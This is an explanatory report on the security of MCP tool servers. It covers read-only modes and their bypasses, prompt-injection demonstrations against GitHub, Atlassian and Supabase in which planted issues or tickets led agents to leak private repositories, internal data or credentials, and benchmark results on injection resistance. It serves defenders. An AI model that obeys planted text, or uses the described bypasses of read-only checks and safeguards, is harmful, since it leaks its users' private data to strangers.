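| GitHub | The token's owner | Chosen repositories and individual tools | Five toolsets; repositories depend on the token | Approved servers in some Copilot clients; logging of tool calls unknown |
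| Snowflake | The signed-in user, under a role | Individual tools and data granted to one role | No server until the customer creates one; then the user's default role | Grants, allowed roles and network rules; logging of tool calls unknown |
| Neon | The user's sign-in or an API key | Unknown | Full access | Activity logs for each project; control over clients unknown |
| Asana | The signed-in user | Named workspaces, which the client's developer sets | All apps allowed | Allow, block or approve each client; export usage (top plans only) |
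| Atlassian | The signed-in user, or the account behind an API token | Read, write or search for each app, with blocks on particular content | Partner domains allowed | Domains, permissions, API tokens and internet addresses; a log of every call |
| Notion | The signed-in member | Unknown below the member's own access | Members can connect clients | Limit clients and approve them centrally (Enterprise plan); list and revoke connections |

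### Limits that customers must switch on

Most of the narrow scopes in the table are optional, so they protect only the customers who set them, and those customers were likely already careful about security. A developer who pastes in the shortest Supabase address that works has probably not read the security page. Zapier, which connects business applications, enables its MCP service by default for all accounts, including Enterprise ones, and an administrator has to contact a Zapier account manager to disable it for a workspace (Zapier).

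Asana and Notion offer control over AI clients only on their top plans, and Atlassian charges extra for hiding content from agents. A small company can connect an agent as easily as a large one, but it has fewer ways to limit its access and often has no one responsible for doing so.

Vendors defend broad defaults mainly by arguing that the agent gets no access that the user didn't already have. Atlassian says its server inherits the permissions and controls that customers already trust, and contrasts this with "a parallel system your security team has to bend around". The argument has some merit, because companies have spent years deciding who can see what in Jira, and a second set of rules for agents would create more room for mistakes. A server that could do nothing until an administrator configured it would also be useless to people who wanted to try it briefly, and some of them would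 find a less careful way to connect.

Permissions that suit a person don't necessarily suit that person's agent. Companies often give employees more access than they need each day and trust them not to misuse it. A support manager who can delete a project won't do so because a stranger's ticket suggests it, but an agent with the same access might. Atlassian advises customers to give an AI only the minimum access and tools it needs, and describes the use of MCP clients as "a customer-elected action" (Atlassian). This leaves customers to narrow the agent's access themselves.

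Supabase argues instead that it built its server for prototyping and testing. With invented data in a development database, broad access does little harm and saves a lot of clicking. The company advises customers never to connect an agent to production data, meaning the live data of real users. But in the same September 2025 post, it conceded that many people who build software mainly by prompting an AI develop directly on their live database and have no security team to object. If that is right, the broad default is safe mainly for customers who already keep a separate development database.

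Supabase has since partly worked around this by filling in the project, read-only and feature settings in the server address that customers copy from its dashboard or documentation. Customers would have to remove those settings to get broader access. The sample configuration in the server's public code repository still gives the address without them.

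## What does read-only mode prevent?

Read-only mode, one of the settings that Supabase now fills in for its customers, is meant to stop an agent from changing data. Many database vendors offer a setting with this name, but the protection varies. A server may hide the tools that write data, check the text of each query, run queries in a read-only transaction, or log in as a database user without write permission. Some servers combine several of these methods.

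### Four ways to block a write

The simplest way to enforce read-only mode is to hide the write tools. MongoDB, another database vendor, has an option, off by default, that limits its server to tools that read data, connect to a database or look up metadata. GitHub's read-only mode overrides every other setting and disables write tools even when a customer has explicitly asked for them, according to the GitHub guide quoted in Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026).

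The vendor's server enforces this limit, so it depends on the server's code and on each tool having one purpose. A tool that lists GitHub issues can't close one. But a database server often has a tool that runs any command in SQL, the language for querying and changing databases, and hiding the other tools doesn't restrict what that one can do. Neon at one point warned in its instructions that read-only mode limited which tools an agent could use but not which SQL it could run, so the agent could still insert, change and delete rows. However, Neon also said in a blog post that such commands would fail with a read-only transaction error. A customer who saw only the blog post could have connected an agent to real data with much less protection than they expected.

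For a while, Neon's server didn't even hide write tools in read-only mode. Neon's *Read-Only Mode Fix* explains that the server had code to filter them out, but the code never ran because a bug made the server treat every connection as having full access. Neon (2026) announced in January that its VS Code extension could restrict the server to both read-only tools and read-only transactions.

A server can instead inspect each query and reject any that looks like a write. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, does this in its Postgres server with a list of forbidden keywords and functions. AWS Labs' *Amazon Aurora Postgres MCP Server* calls the check "best effort" and says it isn't a security boundary, because no list can cover every dangerous construct. The check is on unless the customer adds an option that allows writes, but some sample configurations on the same page include that option, so anyone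 who copies one without removing it gets a server that can write.

More elaborate checkers parse a query's structure before allowing or rejecting it, but they can also miss things. VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* describes an open-source server that failed to check function names in one part of a query, so an attacker could read files that the restricted mode should have protected. In early December 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-85620* still listed no fixed version.

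A transaction is a group of commands that the database treats as one unit. If the server opens a transaction as read-only, the database rejects any write inside it, so the server does not have to guess from a query's wording whether it will write data. The server must still make sure that the agent's query stays inside the transaction.

The last method is to log in as a database user without write permission. The database then rejects any write the server sends, even if the server has a bug. This works only if somebody sets that user's permissions correctly and gives the server no stronger login. It also covers only actions inside the database. Supabase runs SQL as a read-only Postgres user and separately disables tools that pause projects or deploy functions.

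Vendors that offer several protections against writes tend to rank database permissions first. The CockroachDB server registers only read tools by default and makes its database sessions read-only, but Cockroach Labs' *CockroachDB MCP Server* describes the database user's permissions as the real boundary. Couchbase's *Read-Only Mode* describes the mode, which is on by default, as an extra layer on top of database permissions.

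AWS's recent record supports that ranking. In August and September 2026, AWS published four bulletins about vulnerabilities in the read-only modes of its database servers. In AWS's *CVE-2026-18954* (2026), a DocumentDB server did not catch some operations that write data. In AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026), a MySQL server's check missed commands written in a certain way. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) attributes a similar failure in the Postgres server to gaps in the blocklist.

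The most serious vulnerability, described in AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), could let an attacker run commands on the machine that hosts a Postgres database. It affected only customers who ran their own database and had given the server's database user either unlimited rights or specific permission to run programs. AWS has fixed all four vulnerabilities, and every bulletin also recommends using a database user with few rights. GitLab's *CVE-2026-35402* (2026) and *CVE-2025-58337* (2025) record read-only bypasses, since fixed, in other vendors' servers for the Neo4j and Apache Doris databases.

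Hidden tools and blocklists are still worth having. An agent that misunderstands a request and tries to delete a table will probably use an ordinary command, which a blocklist will catch. A blocklist is less reliable against an attacker, who can keep rewording a command until one version gets through.

### How the PostgreSQL reference server failed

In November 2024, Anthropic released a PostgreSQL (Postgres) reference server, an example implementation that other developers could use or copy. It let an agent look up a database's structure and run queries, and Anthropic described it as read-only. For each query, the server opened a read-only transaction, ran the query and closed the transaction.

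Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes a flaw in this design. The library that passed queries to the database accepted several commands in one request, and the server did not prevent this. A request could therefore end the read-only transaction and then run more commands with all the rights of the server's database user. If that user could delete tables, so could anyone who could influence the agent's queries, such as a member of the public using a chatbot built on the server. Datadog's researchers demonstrated the vulnerability on a test database.

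Postgres worked correctly, refusing every write while the transaction lasted. But only the server's code could keep the whole request inside the transaction, and it failed to do so. Read-only mode therefore depended on a few lines of the server's code as well as on the database.

A database user without write permission would have prevented the deletions, and Datadog recommends using one in any case. But an attacker without write permission could still have made other people's queries fail, because the server reused database connections and one caller's changes to a connection's settings could affect the next caller. The fix limits each request to one command and discards the connection after every call.

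A security researcher had reported the flaw eight days after the server's release. Datadog found it independently and sent Anthropic a report and a patch on 1 April 2025. On 9 April it also sent the patch to Zed Industries, which maintained its own version of the server and released a fix that day. On 29 May, six months after the first report, Anthropic corrected its public code and archived the server, along with others it considered unready for production. It never released the corrected code as a package. When Datadog published its account in August, people were still downloading the vulnerable package about 21,000 times a week. The server remained archived in October 2026, according to the data company Peliqan. Datadog advises against using it with any database that needs protection from writes, and suggests Zed's version for people who can't switch to a different server.

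A related flaw affected the AI assistant in pgAdmin, a tool for managing Postgres databases. To keep queries inside a read-only transaction, pgAdmin's developers had added a check that each query contained only one command. But the library that ran the check could interpret a query differently from Postgres, so a query could pass the check and still escape the transaction. OSV's *CVE-2026-17351* (2026) lists this as an incomplete fix for an earlier vulnerability.

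### Why MCP's read-only label is a hint

The read-only hint that a server can attach to a tool enforces nothing. It is one of four yes-or-no annotations that server developers have been able to set since March 2025. The others cover whether a tool's changes can be destructive, whether a repeated call is safe, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026) explains that, by default, a client should assume a tool without annotations can write, destroy data and reach outside systems, and isn't safe to call twice. Many servers provide no annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply these defaults.

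According to *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI's command-line coding agent, Codex CLI, may approve a call automatically if the tool is labelled read-only, but always asks the user first if the tool is labelled destructive. GitHub says that VS Code skips the permission prompt for the tools in GitHub's read-only set-up.

MCP's developers argued about these labels from the start. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what a client could do with a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer thought clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. They settled on calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it, based on what it knows about the server. The documentation for MCP's Java library, Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, is still close to Hosmer's view and says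 clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

Most clients treat a server as trusted once the user has installed it, according to the protocol's maintainers. This makes the rule about untrusted servers fairly weak, since these clients will also rely on the labels of a malicious server that the user installed by mistake.

Even an accurate read-only label can mislead, because it tells users only whether a tool changes data, not whether it exposes private data. Skipping the approval prompt for read-only tools is reasonable if the user mainly fears deletion, but it leaves the user more exposed to theft because the agent can then collect private data without approval. Supabase recommends that customers keep manual approval on for every tool call, including reads.

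By March 2026, developers had submitted five proposals for new annotations or related features, one written jointly by GitHub and OpenAI. Some would describe how sensitive or trustworthy a tool's data is, so that a client could detect when the agent had read untrusted text and require approval for more of its later actions. In July, a working group was still debating whether annotations should be able to change between calls and whether tool results should also carry them (Model Context Protocol).

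### One database with tickets and credentials

Suppose the support manager's company keeps its tickets in one database table and its software's login credentials for outside services in another. A developer asks an agent to read the latest tickets, and a stranger has planted an instruction in one of them. Researchers demonstrated an attack on a Supabase database arranged like this in 2025. The table compares four ways of connecting the agent, assuming that the agent has no other tools and that customers can read the replies to their own tickets.

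| Set-up | Private data? | Untrusted text? | Outward channel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | Yes, credentials and all tickets | Yes | Yes, a reply to the stranger's ticket |
| Read-only access | Yes, credentials and all tickets | Yes | No |
| Database user barred from the credentials table but able to write replies | Some: other customers' tickets, but not the credentials | Yes | Yes, a reply to the stranger's ticket |
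| Separate development project with invented data | No | No | No, if outsiders can't see the project |

Willison points out that read-only mode removes one leg of the lethal trifecta, because the agent can no longer write the stolen data where the attacker will see it (second row). The stranger's instruction may still mislead it, but the agent can't post the credentials in the ticket. The benefit is substantial and the setting takes seconds to switch on, but only about 17% of users enable GitHub's read-only mode, according to MCP's maintainers.

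Willison nevertheless thought the risk of connecting a read-only server to a database was enormous. Supabase had introduced read-only mode because most people worried that a model would delete or change their data, but in September 2025 it concluded that prompt injection remained the main concern even with the mode on.

The agent can still read the credentials, and the "No" in the second row holds only while it has no other tools. If the developer has also connected a GitHub server that can write, the agent could post the credentials in a public issue, even with read-only mode on the database working as promised. A tool accurately labeled read-only could also leak them. A web search, for example, changes nothing, but it sends the search terms to an outside company, which is why MCP has a separate hint for tools that deal with the outside world. If the stolen credentials allow writing to some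 other service, the attacker can make changes there.

If the company bars the database user from the credentials table, the database won't return those rows even if a stranger deceives the agent, so no connected tool can leak them. This doesn't protect other customers' tickets, which are also private, and some may contain passwords that people have pasted in. The company also has to set the permissions carefully. AWS's sample read-only user can read every table in the database's standard group of tables, including any that developers add later. If the company kept its credentials in that group, a user created from the sample could read them.

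Supabase and Neon both recommend using a separate development project or database branch with invented or disguised data. This prevents theft of private data by keeping it out of the agent's reach, but only if the connection is limited to that project or branch. Copying real tickets into it would bring back text written by strangers, and removing customers' names from the tickets wouldn't necessarily remove a planted instruction.

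A developer building the ticket system can usually work with invented tickets, but the support manager needs a summary of real complaints. For the manager's job, the company could combine the second and third rows by giving the agent a database user whose only permission is to read the tickets table. The company would also have to exclude from that session any tool that can send data out, which no setting on the database server can do.

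## How did planted text make agents leak data through GitHub, Atlassian and Supabase?

In mid-2025, three security companies showed that a stranger's text could make an agent leak private data through a vendor's tool server. Invariant Labs used GitHub's server, Cato Networks used Atlassian's, and General Analysis used Supabase's. All three cases were demonstrations in which the researchers planted the text themselves in purpose-built set-ups, and none of the companies reported a real victim. In each case, the vendor's server alone supplied the whole lethal trifecta.

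### GitHub: an issue from a stranger

Invariant Labs, an AI security company in Zurich, published its demonstration on 26 May 2025. Its researchers created a test user with several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pac-Man game. The user had connected GitHub's server to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application. Anyone on GitHub can open an issue in a public repository to report a bug or ask for a change. The researchers opened one in the game's repository, asking for more information about the author.

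The user then told the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted one, searched the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request in the public repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request disclosed the names of private repositories, the test user's salary and a plan to move to South America. The agent used Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model. Invariant described the model as highly aligned and the text Invariant had planted as fairly simple.

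The task needed only the public repository, but the agent could also reach the private ones because, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* pointed out, it worked through the user's account. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. Invariant's researchers thought this would often not help, because many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching what the agent does.

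Invariant called its finding a critical vulnerability in GitHub's server, but later in the same post said that the server's code had no flaw and that the problem came from how the parts of the system fit together. A user might reasonably want an agent to read an issue, read a private file or open a pull request. These actions become dangerous when an agent does all three in one session on a stranger's instructions, and GitHub's server has no way to detect that. Invariant concluded that GitHub couldn't solve this alone by changing its server, and that the protection had to go into the system that runs the agent.

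Invariant's main proposal was to limit an agent to one repository per session. Software between the client and the server would compare each call with earlier ones and block any that named a different repository. This would have stopped the demonstrated attack, but it would also stop a developer from asking an agent to copy a fix from one project to another. Invariant, which sells software that enforces such rules, thought token permissions were often too rigid to be enough on their own. But a token limited to the game's repository would have stopped this leak without extra software.

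### What GitHub changed

When GitHub announced the scan for leaked passwords and keys in August 2025, it said that public issues and comments can contain instructions that trick agents into pasting credentials into tool calls. The scan checks what an agent sends to the remote server in calls that involve public repositories, and blocks the call if it finds a secret. Users can usually override the block. By July 2026, GitHub had extended this "push protection" to private repositories covered by Advanced Security, a paid product, even if push protection is off in the repository's own settings.

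The scan would not have stopped Invariant's demonstration, because a salary and a list of repository names aren't the kind of secrets it looks for. It should be more useful when an agent has taken login credentials from a connected database and is about to post them on GitHub.

In December, GitHub (2025) introduced two measures against planted text. One, on by default, removes text that a person viewing the page wouldn't see, such as invisible characters and hidden parts of code blocks. This makes human review more useful, since the reviewer and the model now read roughly the same text. It would have done little against Invariant's issue, because the request there was visible.

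The other measure, Lockdown mode, withholds what untrusted people write in public repositories. Trusted people are those with push access, meaning permission to change the repository's code directly. If the agent tries to read an issue or pull request written by anyone else, the server returns an error. The server also removes untrusted people's comments and reviews from the results. Private repositories are unaffected.

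Someone had proposed a similar filter on the server's public issue tracker soon after the demonstration. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* called the idea interesting but crude, because it would hide many useful contributions. Lockdown mode has the same problem. It would have hidden the planted issue from Invariant's test user, but that user had asked about open issues, and on a popular project the mode would hide most of them because they come from people without push access. GitHub left the mode off by default, so it protects only customers who turn it on and can do without outside contributions.

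Lockdown mode also had a vulnerability. When a company ran one copy of GitHub's server for several people with Lockdown mode on, the server kept using the first person's login to check whose content to trust, even when someone else made the request, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026). The server could therefore misjudge which repositories a person was allowed to see. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644 · Github · Github Mcp Server* reports that the protection could fail completely if the first person's token expired. GitHub fixed this in version 1.1.2. The fault resembles the caller identity confusion that Huang and colleagues found in other servers, but here it was in a security feature.

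### GitHub's own agents in 2026

GitHub built a more flexible filter for Agentic Workflows, a product that starts an agent in response to events in a repository, such as a new issue. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that the filter assigns each item a trust level based on the author's relationship to the project and whether a maintainer has accepted the item. Code that maintainers have merged ranks highest, followed by items from the project's owners, members and collaborators, then other contributors, then people with no history on the project. The maintainer sets a minimum level, and the filter removes everything below it before the model reads the results.

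A maintainer can also raise the level of a single item by adding a label to it. This makes the filter much less crude than Lockdown mode, since a stranger's bug report can reach the agent, but a person has to look at the report first. The filter also bases trust on accounts, so an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account gets the maintainer's level.

According to GitHub, the filter admits content from public repositories only if it comes from owners, members, collaborators or a few other trusted sources, unless the maintainer chooses another level. For private repositories, it applies no minimum level by default. The policy also covers every repository the agent's token can reach unless the maintainer narrows it.

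The filter comes from a security model that gives each piece of data an integrity label, which records how trustworthy it is, and a secrecy label, which records where it came from. Enforcing both would address the 2025 demonstration, because an agent that had read a private repository could no longer write to a public one. So far, GitHub enforces only integrity. It tracks the movement of private data but doesn't block it, and GitHub Next acknowledged that the filter "cannot prevent leaks across repos".

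In July 2026, researchers at Noma Security demonstrated a leak through GitHub that they named GitLost. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that they planted text in an issue in a public repository. The workflow they tested started when a person or an automation assigned an issue. It could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones, and it replied to issues with public comments. The agent copied the README, a project's introductory file, from a private repository into one of these comments without human approval. GitHub had safeguards against this, but Noma got past them with a small change of wording.

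According to MCP Directory's *GitLost*, this workflow included GitHub's tool server, running in read-only mode. A separate component handled the workflow's output and presumably posted the comment. If so, read-only mode worked as intended, and the data leaked through the output component.

It is less clear what happened to the integrity filter. GitHub's default for public repositories should hide an issue written by a stranger. The configuration that MCP Directory published sets the minimum trust level from a variable, so it doesn't show how strict the filter was in Noma's test.

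Noma told GitHub before publishing. Its researchers said no code change could fix the problem, and GitHub had not yet documented it in July, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. So a customer in late 2026 has several ways to reduce the risk that Invariant demonstrated, but most of them are optional, and GitHub's own agent product has shown the same weakness.

### Atlassian: a ticket from outside the company

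Atlassian released its server in May 2025. On 19 June, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) of Cato Networks, a network security company, demonstrated an attack on it in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. They used Jira Service Management, which lets outsiders file support tickets for a company's staff to answer. In the demonstration, a support engineer had a Claude model use Atlassian's server to handle a ticket that contained planted text.

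The engineer's agent collected internal data and wrote it into the ticket, where the outsider who had filed the ticket could read it. Only the agent, not the outsider, connected to Atlassian's tool server. Cato's researchers also used a search engine to find many companies' public support portals, which they described as potential targets. The search didn't show how many companies were vulnerable, because a company with a public portal may not connect agents to its tickets.

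Waizel and colleagues also described, but did not demonstrate, a scenario in which an attacker takes over a partner company's email account and files a request. An employee's agent then adds a misleading link to every open Jira issue, and staff who trust their own issue tracker might click on it. The agent doesn't have to read anything private, since the harm comes entirely from its write access.

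The main demonstration used a support engineer's permissions. Atlassian's server kept data "within permissioned boundaries", as the company had advertised, but it applied the engineer's permissions to an instruction from someone who did not have them.

On the day of publication, Willison (2025) wrote that he couldn't tell whether Atlassian had responded with a fix, and that it was hard to see what the company could fix. He called any server that supplies all three parts of the lethal trifecta "insecure by design". To stop data from leaving, he advised requiring a person to confirm any reply that an outsider might see before an agent posts it.

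Atlassian later published a note to customers about the risks of MCP. The note doesn't mention Cato's demonstration, but it names prompt injection, and Atlassian concedes that models are "highly susceptible to unexpected instructions". Atlassian suggests limiting the agent's access, requiring a person's approval before any action that changes data, and logging what the agent does. This advice is sensible and close to Willison's, but customers have to carry out all of it themselves.

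Atlassian's product changes since then have mostly given administrators more control. According to Atlassian, they can now turn the server's write permission on or off for the whole organisation, overriding settings elsewhere in the product. Turning it off would have stopped the agent in Cato's demonstration from putting the data in the ticket, but it would also stop support staff from using the agent to answer tickets, which is a large part of why a support desk would want one.

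The other controls help less with this kind of attack. Blocking unfamiliar AI applications would not have helped, because the engineer in the demonstration was using a legitimate one. Hiding confidential material from agents would reduce what a stranger could obtain, but that protection doesn't cover API tokens, which the dedicated tools for Jira Service Management require. It is therefore missing in the product Cato used.

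In late 2026, Atlassian still warns that MCP clients act with the user's existing permissions, and tells users to review important changes before confirming them. Its controls treat all writes alike, although Willison had suggested singling out replies that an outsider can read. An administrator therefore can't easily allow internal edits while holding back messages to customers.

### Supabase: a ticket and a table of credentials

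General Analysis demonstrated a leak from a support system with a Supabase database, and Willison wrote about it on 6 July 2025. A developer asks an agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, to list the latest tickets. Planted text in one ticket makes the agent read a private table of tokens for connecting to other services and add its contents to the ticket as a new message, where the customer who filed it can see them.

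*When AI Has Root*, by Pomerium, a company that sells access-control software, describes what each party could do. The customer could only create their own tickets and messages. The human support worker could read and reply to tickets but had no access to sensitive tables, so a stranger who fooled the worker would not have obtained any credentials. The developer's agent did part of the support worker's job, but it had the `service_role`, which let it run any command on any table.

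Supabase replied in September 2025. It defended its row-level security and argued that the weakness would affect any tool that lets a model repeatedly fetch or change private data, not just MCP or Supabase. It also said there were no reports of a customer suffering a data leak through MCP.

That statement is useful because some coverage gave the impression that a leak had happened, but it is weaker than a finding that no leak occurred. An agent that follows planted text makes ordinary calls with a valid login, so a customer who isn't reading the logs may never notice a leak to report. The statement also dates from September 2025, when agents were making far fewer calls than they do now.

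By July 2025, Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only configuration limited to one project. Willison credited the company for this but noted that its stated reason was to prevent unintended changes, and he asked for a plain warning about planted text. Supabase had also started wrapping query results in a warning to the model not to follow commands in the data. It had tested the warning on less capable models, which are easier to fool, and experimented with a separate model to detect dangerous text.

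In September the company described these measures under the heading "Where We Got It Wrong". They had reduced the risk but not removed it, and the company concluded that such guardrails weren't enough. It said the real fix was never to connect an agent to production data. For companies that run the whole system, including the model, it recommended CaMeL, a design in which one model reads untrusted text and a separate model controls the tools.

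### How Supabase's advice has changed

In May 2026, the first recommendation in Supabase's documentation was still "Don't connect to production", and Supabase described the server as designed only for development and testing. By November, the recommendation had become "Protect production data". Supabase now tells customers to connect to a live project only when the task requires it, and then to limit the agent to that project, use read-only mode, give it few tools and run the narrowest query that will answer the question.

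The change probably reflects what customers were already doing. The new documentation includes advice for unattended agents that monitor live systems, and an agent can't investigate a fault in a live database using invented data. Supabase had also admitted in 2025 that many of its customers build directly on their live database. Customers who would have ignored the old rule can at least use the new advice to lower the risk. But Supabase has given up, as a general rule, the one measure it had called the real fix, and the measures that replace it still let an agent read real customers' data alongside text those customers wrote.

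Supabase has delivered some of the improvements it promised in 2025. Customers who connect with an access token can now limit it to one project and to the permissions their tools need. Supabase also now runs the server itself, which it did not do at the time of the demonstration.

Supabase's server now asks the user to confirm commands it recognises as destructive, but if the client doesn't support confirmations, the command runs without one. Supabase calls the feature a guardrail and warns that some clients answer automatically. Confirmation helps prevent accidental deletion, but it has little bearing on the 2025 demonstration, in which the agent read one table and added a row to another.

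The documentation also kept its warning that the text wrapped around query results is "not foolproof". The agent has gained new abilities by default. For instance, it can run queries saved in notebooks by anyone with access to the project, even if the customer has turned off the database tools. Supabase asks for confirmation before most notebook queries that change data, and refuses to run those queries if the client can't show the confirmation request.

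Before the reader chooses any options, the sample address in Supabase's November documentation contains neither the read-only setting nor the project setting, despite what Supabase said in July 2026 about filling them in. A customer who copied it would get a server that can write to every project. The sample that Willison quoted from in July 2025 had both protections on.

### Comparing the three

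| | GitHub | Atlassian | Supabase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the planted text was | An issue in a public repository | A support ticket from outside | A support ticket from a customer |
| Rights the agent used | The user's access to public and private repositories | A support engineer's ordinary access | A database role exempt from row-level security |
| What leaked in the test | Repository names and personal details | Internal company data | Credentials for other services |
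| Where it appeared | A public pull request | The outsider's ticket | The customer's ticket |
| Did the task need those rights? | No | Largely | No |
| Most relevant control in late 2026 | Lockdown mode, off by default | A switch that disables all writing | Read-only mode and narrower tokens, both optional |

The row about the task matters most for judging the customer's part. In the GitHub and Supabase cases, the customer could have given the agent less access and still got the work done. Looking at issues in a public repository doesn't require access to private repositories, and listing tickets doesn't require access to a table of credentials.

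The support engineer had less room to do so. Answering tickets requires reading text from strangers, looking up internal information and writing replies that strangers can see. A company could keep the agent away from some confidential pages, but it couldn't remove any of the three abilities without removing part of the job. The Atlassian demonstration required no careless setting, so it seems the most troubling of the three, even though Supabase's exposed more dangerous data.

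### Was it the vendor, the customer or the model?

Press accounts have tended to partly blame customers. Heise online wrote that the GitHub demonstration assumed a somewhat reckless user, but that this was probably realistic. A year later, Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) described the GitLost workflow as misconfigured. The criticism has some merit, since a workflow that answers strangers in public has no obvious need to read private repositories.

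The argument that the customer was careless is weaker where the risky setting came from the vendor's default. GitHub's integrity policy covers all reachable repositories unless someone narrows it, and Supabase's sample address can expose every project. Calling these customers careless means expecting them to know about an attack that surprised many professional developers in 2025. The argument also fails for the support engineer, unless nearly every support desk that uses an agent is misconfigured.

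In all three demonstrations, the model made the immediate mistake by treating a stranger's text as its user's wishes. Invariant argued that better training wouldn't be enough. A general-purpose model can't know which of a company's repositories must be kept separate, and copying private code into a public repository is what a developer wants when making a project open source. The model would have to recognise reliably who was asking, and David C's argument about commands and data gives reason to doubt that it can. Blaming the model may therefore be accurate, but it doesn't give the customer anything to fix.

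The vendors' servers followed the specification, and nobody found a coding error that caused any of the three leaks. The claim that GitHub couldn't fix the problem alone is true only of a complete fix. Within seven months, GitHub had shipped a setting that would have kept the planted issue away from the agent. Atlassian could give administrators a switch, and Supabase could make narrower tokens. These were all changes to the vendors' own products, so the vendors could have reduced the risk all along. They can fairly be criticized for releasing servers with broad access first and adding most of the limits later, usually as options.

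Vendors also have information that the AI application lacks. GitHub has records of who wrote each issue and which repositories are public. Atlassian can identify which tickets came from outsiders and which replies outsiders can read. The AI application has the user's request and what the agent has read so far, including through other companies' servers. Stopping these leaks without blocking ordinary work requires combining both sets of information.

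GitHub is in the best position to combine them in Agentic Workflows, where its own software sits between the agent and the data, but even there it only records the movement of private data. When a support manager connects Claude to Atlassian, one company runs the application and another runs the server. Atlassian would have to mark each ticket as internal or external in a form that Claude's software understands, and that software would have to act on the mark. Some annotations proposed for MCP would carry this kind of information.

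## Who can stop an agent from obeying planted text?

To prevent leaks like those in the three demonstrations, a defence must stop the agent from following the planted text or block the resulting action. This defence can be in the language model, the host application, the vendor's server, or a gateway, which is software that a company places between its AI applications and the servers they use.

| Place | Information available there | What it can do | Who controls it |
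|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Everything in its context, as one run of text | Carry on with the user's task | The AI laboratory |
| Host | The user's request, plus calls and results from every connected server | Ask the user, block a call, switch off a tool | The application's developer and the user |
| Vendor's server | The token, the call, and records such as who wrote a ticket | Refuse a call, withhold data or label it | The vendor and the customer's administrator |
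| Gateway | Calls and results for all the servers behind it | Apply company rules, block calls, keep a log | The customer's IT staff |

### Training the model to ignore planted text

A laboratory can train a model to keep to the user's task when a ticket or web page contains an instruction. Training only changes how often planted text fools the model, so laboratories attack their models repeatedly and measure how often the attacks succeed. They publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's cards are especially useful because they separate the results by the kind of work the agent is doing. VentureBeat pointed out in June 2026 that other cards did not.

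Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 includes results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company. The benchmark builds on a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government AI institutes in the UK and US. Participants tried to make agents leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or make unintended payments in 28 scenarios. The final test used 1,130 of their attacks, chosen because they tended to work on more than one model.

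Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time with a single attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15. The rates for the previous version, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards, while the other companies' models may have had some, so this difference doesn't obviously favour Claude. The comparison dates from July and doesn't rank the models available in December.

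Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because a new attack may still work on a model that resists them. So it also ran tests meant to reflect attackers who adapt. For coding and computer use (where the model operates a graphical screen), an automated attacker from Gray Swan refined its attempts. For browsing, professional testers supplied the attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios where at least one attempt succeeded. All the models used extended thinking (reasoning at length before acting).

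| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 7.03% (23) | 0.56% (13) | 0.18% (4) |
| Computer use: 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 7.14% (7) | 0.54% (1) | 0.25% (1) |
| Browsing: 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 31.5% (81) | 3.70% (11) | 0% (0) |

The coding and computer-use tests used probes as safeguards, which inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. The browsing test used "auto mode", which combines probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. Anthropic describes these safeguards as features of its products, so a customer who runs the same model in another company's application may not have them.

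Models became much better at resisting planted text during 2026. In February, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface had a 78.6% success rate by the 200th attempt. That equals 11 of 14, which suggests that the test had as many scenarios as the July one, where Opus 5 failed in one. The Decoder contrasted the browsing result with OpenAI's admission the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The browsing result is impressive, but 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a failure rate of around 2% in similar situations. The adaptive tests also didn't cover an agent working through a vendor's tool server. The tool-use scenarios in Gray Swan's benchmark are the closest to the support manager's case.

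According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test reported. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), made a stronger claim, calling the model "more resistant". The system card for Claude Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), also covers prompt injection.

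### Why a low failure rate can still matter

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the 0.2% rate for Opus 5, that chance is 3% for 15 attempts, 18% for 100 and 86% for 1,000. Filing a support ticket is free, so an attacker can make many attempts.

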